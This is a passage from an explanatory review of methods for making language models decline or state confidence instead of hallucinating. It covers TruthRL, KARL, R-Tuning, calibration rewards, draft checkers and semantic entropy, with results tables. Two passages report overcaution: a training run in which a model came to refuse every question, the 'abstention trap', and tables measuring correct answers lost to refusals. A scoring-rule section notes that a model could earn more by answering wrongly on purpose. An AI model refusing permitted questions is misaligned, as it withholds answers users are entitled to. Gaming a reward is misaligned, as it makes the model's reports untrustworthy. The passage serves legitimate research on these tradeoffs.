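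Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 8B. The shares of questions the model declined to answer are calculated from the other figures.

| Training | Closed-book: right | Wrong | Declined | With retrieved text: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the chat model's own | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
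| Tuning on reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

On closed-book questions, TruthRL reduced wrong answers by about 33 per 100 and right answers by only one. With retrieved text, it reduced wrong answers by 35 per 100 and increased right answers by almost 7, so it helps both when the model relies on stored knowledge and when it is given text. Training that rewarded only right answers produced the most right answers but removed nearly all refusals.

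TruthRL's gains carried over better than R-Tuning's. On the mathematics problems, right answers rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and wrong ones fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. But most of the tests used short factual questions, and none was specifically medical.

Gao and colleagues had more trouble when they trained models with the same reward. Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and refusals, and training on such groups makes refusals more likely. In one run, the model soon refused every question. Once all the answers in a group are refusals, none scores above average, so training stops having any effect. The researchers call this the "abstention trap".

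Their alternative, KARL, sets the reward for each question using a group of the model's answers to it. If at least one answer is right, the model can evidently answer the question, so wrong answers and refusals both get −1. If none is right, a refusal gets +1. In the first of two training stages, only right answers get a reward on half the data, which keeps the model attempting questions. The second stage uses KARL's reward for all the data.

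The model must still decline some questions at the end of the first stage. When the team rewarded only right answers throughout that stage, the model stopped declining altogether and never started again, because there were no refusals left to reward.

On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries that the team also used for training, KARL raised Llama 3.1 8B's right answers from 38.7% to 42.7% and cut its wrong answers from 55.3% to 16.7%. The model declined to answer the other 40.6% of questions. When the team used TruthRL's reward instead, the model got 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong.

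Wei and colleagues' own TruthRL model got 43.8% right and 30.9% wrong on questions from the same collection. They had trained it on other data, so part of KARL's advantage may come from how Gao and colleagues set up the comparison. KARL's reward also has a drawback for uses that require caution, because it encourages a model to guess by scoring a refusal no higher than an error if the model gets the question right even once in many tries.

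Other recent methods vary the reward for refusing to answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains assistants that search, gives a larger reward for declining when the model's chance of being right is low. It reduces that reward when training risks collapsing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) adds a bonus if the model also explains correctly why it can't answer. According to *TIAR* (2026), another method has the user state a risk level t between 0 and 1 and sets the reward for a refusal at 2t − 1. If the rewards for right and wrong answers are +1 and −1, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being right exceeds t. A drug adviser could use a t of 0.9 and a film guide a t of 0.3.

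Such rewards don't always work in practice. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, with a similar reward:

- 1 − τ for a right answer
- −τ for a wrong answer
- 0 for declining

τ is the confidence the prompt requires. At a τ of 0.85, a right answer receives a reward of 0.15 and a wrong one a penalty of 0.85. The researchers compared several ways of training with this reward, but none was consistently better than the others across three runs.

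They point out that if all eight sampled answers are attempts, raising τ lowers every reward by the same amount. Each reward's difference from the group's average then stays the same, so the model gets no signal that errors are penalized more heavily. But they trained on only 504 questions, so the result doesn't contradict TruthRL's.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also report how sure it is and let someone else decide whether to trust the answer. Damani and colleagues used the reward described earlier, c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence.

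A common alternative to Damani and colleagues' formula scores confidence with logarithms. It adds ln q to the reward after a right answer and ln(1 − q) after a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. An answer that has an even chance of being right, given with a confidence of 0.5, then gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. The model would get a higher reward, 0, for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero. Under Damani and colleagues' formula, the even-chance answer gets 0.25 on average and the deliberately wrong one still gets 0.

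Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of cases and both in another third, so the training included questions whose supplied text was incomplete. They then tested the model on six other question sets, including closed-book trivia, science and mathematics. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

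| Training | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | Six other sets: right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration also improved on the six other sets, but the average gap of 0.21 is still large. An overconfident model with that gap might output a confidence of 80% for answers that were right only about 60% of the time, which would make it too unreliable for advice on drug doses.

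Simply telling the model trained with the usual reward to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

The study doesn't include an abstention rate, because the reward trains the model to state its confidence in an answer instead of withholding it. A developer still has to choose a confidence level below which the software hides the answer. When the researchers sampled several answers and weighted each vote by its stated confidence, the winning answer was right more often than with a simple majority vote.

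### Checking a draft before the user reads it

Software can check an answer before showing it. For a long reply, it can split the draft into claims, much as FActScore does, search for evidence for each one, and remove or rewrite any that lack evidence.

This method lets the model answer from supplied text when its stored knowledge has gaps. In *HalluHard*, models with search alone still often cited real sources that didn't support their claims, and the method is also meant to reduce that error.

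The checker makes errors too. Suppose it is right 88% of the time, about as often as *HalluHard*'s judge agreed with people, and a draft contains 18 true claims and 2 false ones. On average, it would remove 1.8 false claims and 2.2 true ones. Searching again for the claims it marked false would keep some of the true ones in the draft, but would also slow the reply.

The method needs no subject-specific training, so it can move from films to medicine fairly easily, but it is only as reliable as the sources it searches. If only one obscure page names the composer of a student film, the checker may miss it and delete the correct name. It may also confirm a wrong date of birth by finding the page the model learned it from.

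Self-verification needs no outside source. After the model has answered, the software shows it the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is true. It then compares the scores that the model gives to the next tokens "True" and "False". If z is the score for "True" minus the score for "False", the estimated chance of a right answer is

P(True) = σ(z)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, as it does in a probe. Because models tend to be overconfident, developers usually adjust the estimate to σ(αz + β). They choose α and β so that it fits a separate set of questions with known answers.

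Terven and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-14B with two sets of closed-book questions. They also trained a separate checker on 8,000 of the model's answers, each labelled right or wrong. The software showed an answer only if the estimated chance that it was right exceeded a threshold. The table's figures are calculated from the published answer and error rates and averaged across the 65% and 85% thresholds.

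| Method | TriviaQA: right | Wrong | Declined | Natural Questions: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the threshold | 45.3% | 34.1% | 20.6% | 14.8% | 42.3% | 42.9% |
| P(True), unadjusted | 45.7% | 25.3% | 29.0% | 15.0% | 35.7% | 49.3% |
| P(True), adjusted | 15.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% | 3.9% | 6.8% | 89.3% |
| Trained checker | 26.4% | 4.5% | 69.1% | 5.4% | 4.1% | 90.5% |

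On TriviaQA, the trained checker let through 11 more correct answers per 100 questions than the adjusted P(True) did, and about the same number of wrong ones. Most of the difference came at the higher threshold, where the adjusted P(True) let through only two answers out of 2,000.

Terven and colleagues trained and adjusted the checker on TriviaQA, then applied it unchanged to Natural Questions. It still separated right answers from wrong ones better than P(True), but it overestimated how likely answers were to be right. At the 65% threshold, 46% of the answers it released were wrong, when no more than 35% should have been. A system that declined every question would have done better on the researchers' own score.

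Strict grading explains some of this. The researchers counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed form, and a partial review found 19 correct answers to Natural Questions that the grader had marked wrong. Correcting these grades brought the checker's score close to zero but not clearly above it. A developer using such a checker for medicine would need medical questions with known answers to set its threshold.

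### Semantic entropy

If a model has no fact to draw on, its answers are likely to change when the software asks again. Semantic entropy, the measure used in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turns this into a number. The software samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing. It then calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. H is zero if all the answers agree, and with ten samples it can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30. Grouping by meaning is necessary because "John Williams" and "It was composed by Williams" are the same answer in different words.

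Suppose a model answers each of these four questions ten times.

| Question | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | H | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the score for *Jaws*? | John Williams 10 | 0 | Right |
| What is the target of sotorasib? | KRAS G12C 7, KRAS G12D 3 | 0.61 | Right |
| Who wrote the score for a little-known student film? | Four names: 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | Wrong |
| At what age does the US task force recommend starting routine breast screening? | 50, ten times | 0 | Out of date |

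For the student film, the sum is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28. With a cut-off of 1, the software would withhold that answer and release the other three.

The last row shows how the method can miss a consistent error. If most of the training text predates the change from 50 to 40, the model may give the old age every time. Its ten answers then agree as closely as the ten about *Jaws*. H depends only on how much the answers agree, so it can't separate the two cases, even with more samples. The method probably misses errors that follow from a strong association, such as the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago, for the same reason. It can therefore detect many gaps in stored knowledge but not false or outdated facts that a model has learned firmly.

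Ten samples also give only a rough estimate. If a model has a 10% chance of giving a different answer each time, all ten will agree in about 35% of cases. Each question also requires generating ten answers instead of one, and then comparing them.

Even so, semantic entropy competes well with abstention training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared it with TruthRL on three open models and three sets of factual questions. They set the cut-off so that both methods answered the same share of questions. Of the answers that semantic entropy withheld, 84.6% would have been wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL and 59.5% for a simple filter based on the probabilities of the answer's words.

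TruthRL still made fewer errors overall, because its training had also improved its answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model only to answer correctly, then used a probe on its hidden states to decide which answers to withhold. When the methods answered the same share of questions, the proportion of wrong answers was on average 1.5 percentage points lower with the new method than with TruthRL, and 8.1 points lower than with R-Tuning. The new method did better than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons.

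Training for accuracy often weakened the model's signs of uncertainty, so the researchers had to fit a new probe afterwards. Earlier results showed that probes often do worse in new fields, so a hospital would probably have to fit one on medical questions. Semantic entropy needs no training, though the best cut-off may vary between fields.

### The price of each error prevented

A stricter system prevents more errors, but preventing each additional error usually loses more right answers than preventing the one before. Wei and colleagues trained TruthRL with three rewards for declining to answer and tested each model on CRAG with retrieved text. The figures below are per 100 questions, and the numbers of right answers are calculated from the published scores.

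| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 prevented 7.5 wrong answers and lost 1.1 right ones, or about one right answer lost for every seven errors prevented. The next increase prevented 3.6 more wrong answers but lost 6.1 more right ones, or 1.7 right answers lost for every error prevented. A model presumably stops giving its least certain answers first, and few of those are right.

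Researchers disagree about how well the reward controls this balance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the reward as a direct and effective control, and the table supports that. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for declining, the share of questions it answered hardly changed. Either way, the developer must retrain the model to change the balance, whereas a filter's cut-off can be different for every user.

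The number of right answers worth losing to prevent an error depends on the penalty for that error. With the penalties used earlier, it is worth losing up to one right answer for every two errors prevented in a film guide, and up to nine for every error prevented in a drug adviser.

Gao and colleagues trained their models only on general questions and then tested them on biomedical ones, so the two penalties can be compared on one set of results. The figures are again per 100 questions, for Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

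| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score at half a point per error | Score at nine points per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the chat model's own | 55.8 | 0.3 | 43.9 | 34 | −339 |
| R-Tuning | 27.9 | 65.6 | 6.5 | 25 | −31 |
| Reward for right answers only | 66.0 | 0 | 34.0 | 49 | −240 |
| TruthRL's reward | 39.0 | 57.0 | 4.0 | 37 | 3 |
| KARL | 57.7 | 32.8 | 9.5 | 53 | −28 |

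All the methods that teach a model to decline reduced errors in this new field, but their effects on right answers differed widely. Compared with the chat model without this training, R-Tuning lost three right answers for every four errors it prevented, and TruthRL's reward lost about two for every five. KARL prevented 34 errors and gained two right answers.

On these results, KARL is the best choice for a film guide, and a model that always answers comes second. Moving from KARL to TruthRL's reward prevents another 5.5 errors but loses 18.7 right answers, or 3.4 for each error prevented. That loss is far too large when a typical error is naming the wrong composer.

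This trade is worthwhile for a drug adviser, for whom preventing one error is worth nine right answers. Under that weighting, TruthRL's reward is the only one in the table that produces a model scoring higher than one that declines every question, and the margin is just three points. The TruthRL model leaves 57 of the 100 questions unanswered, and about one in eleven of its answers is still wrong.
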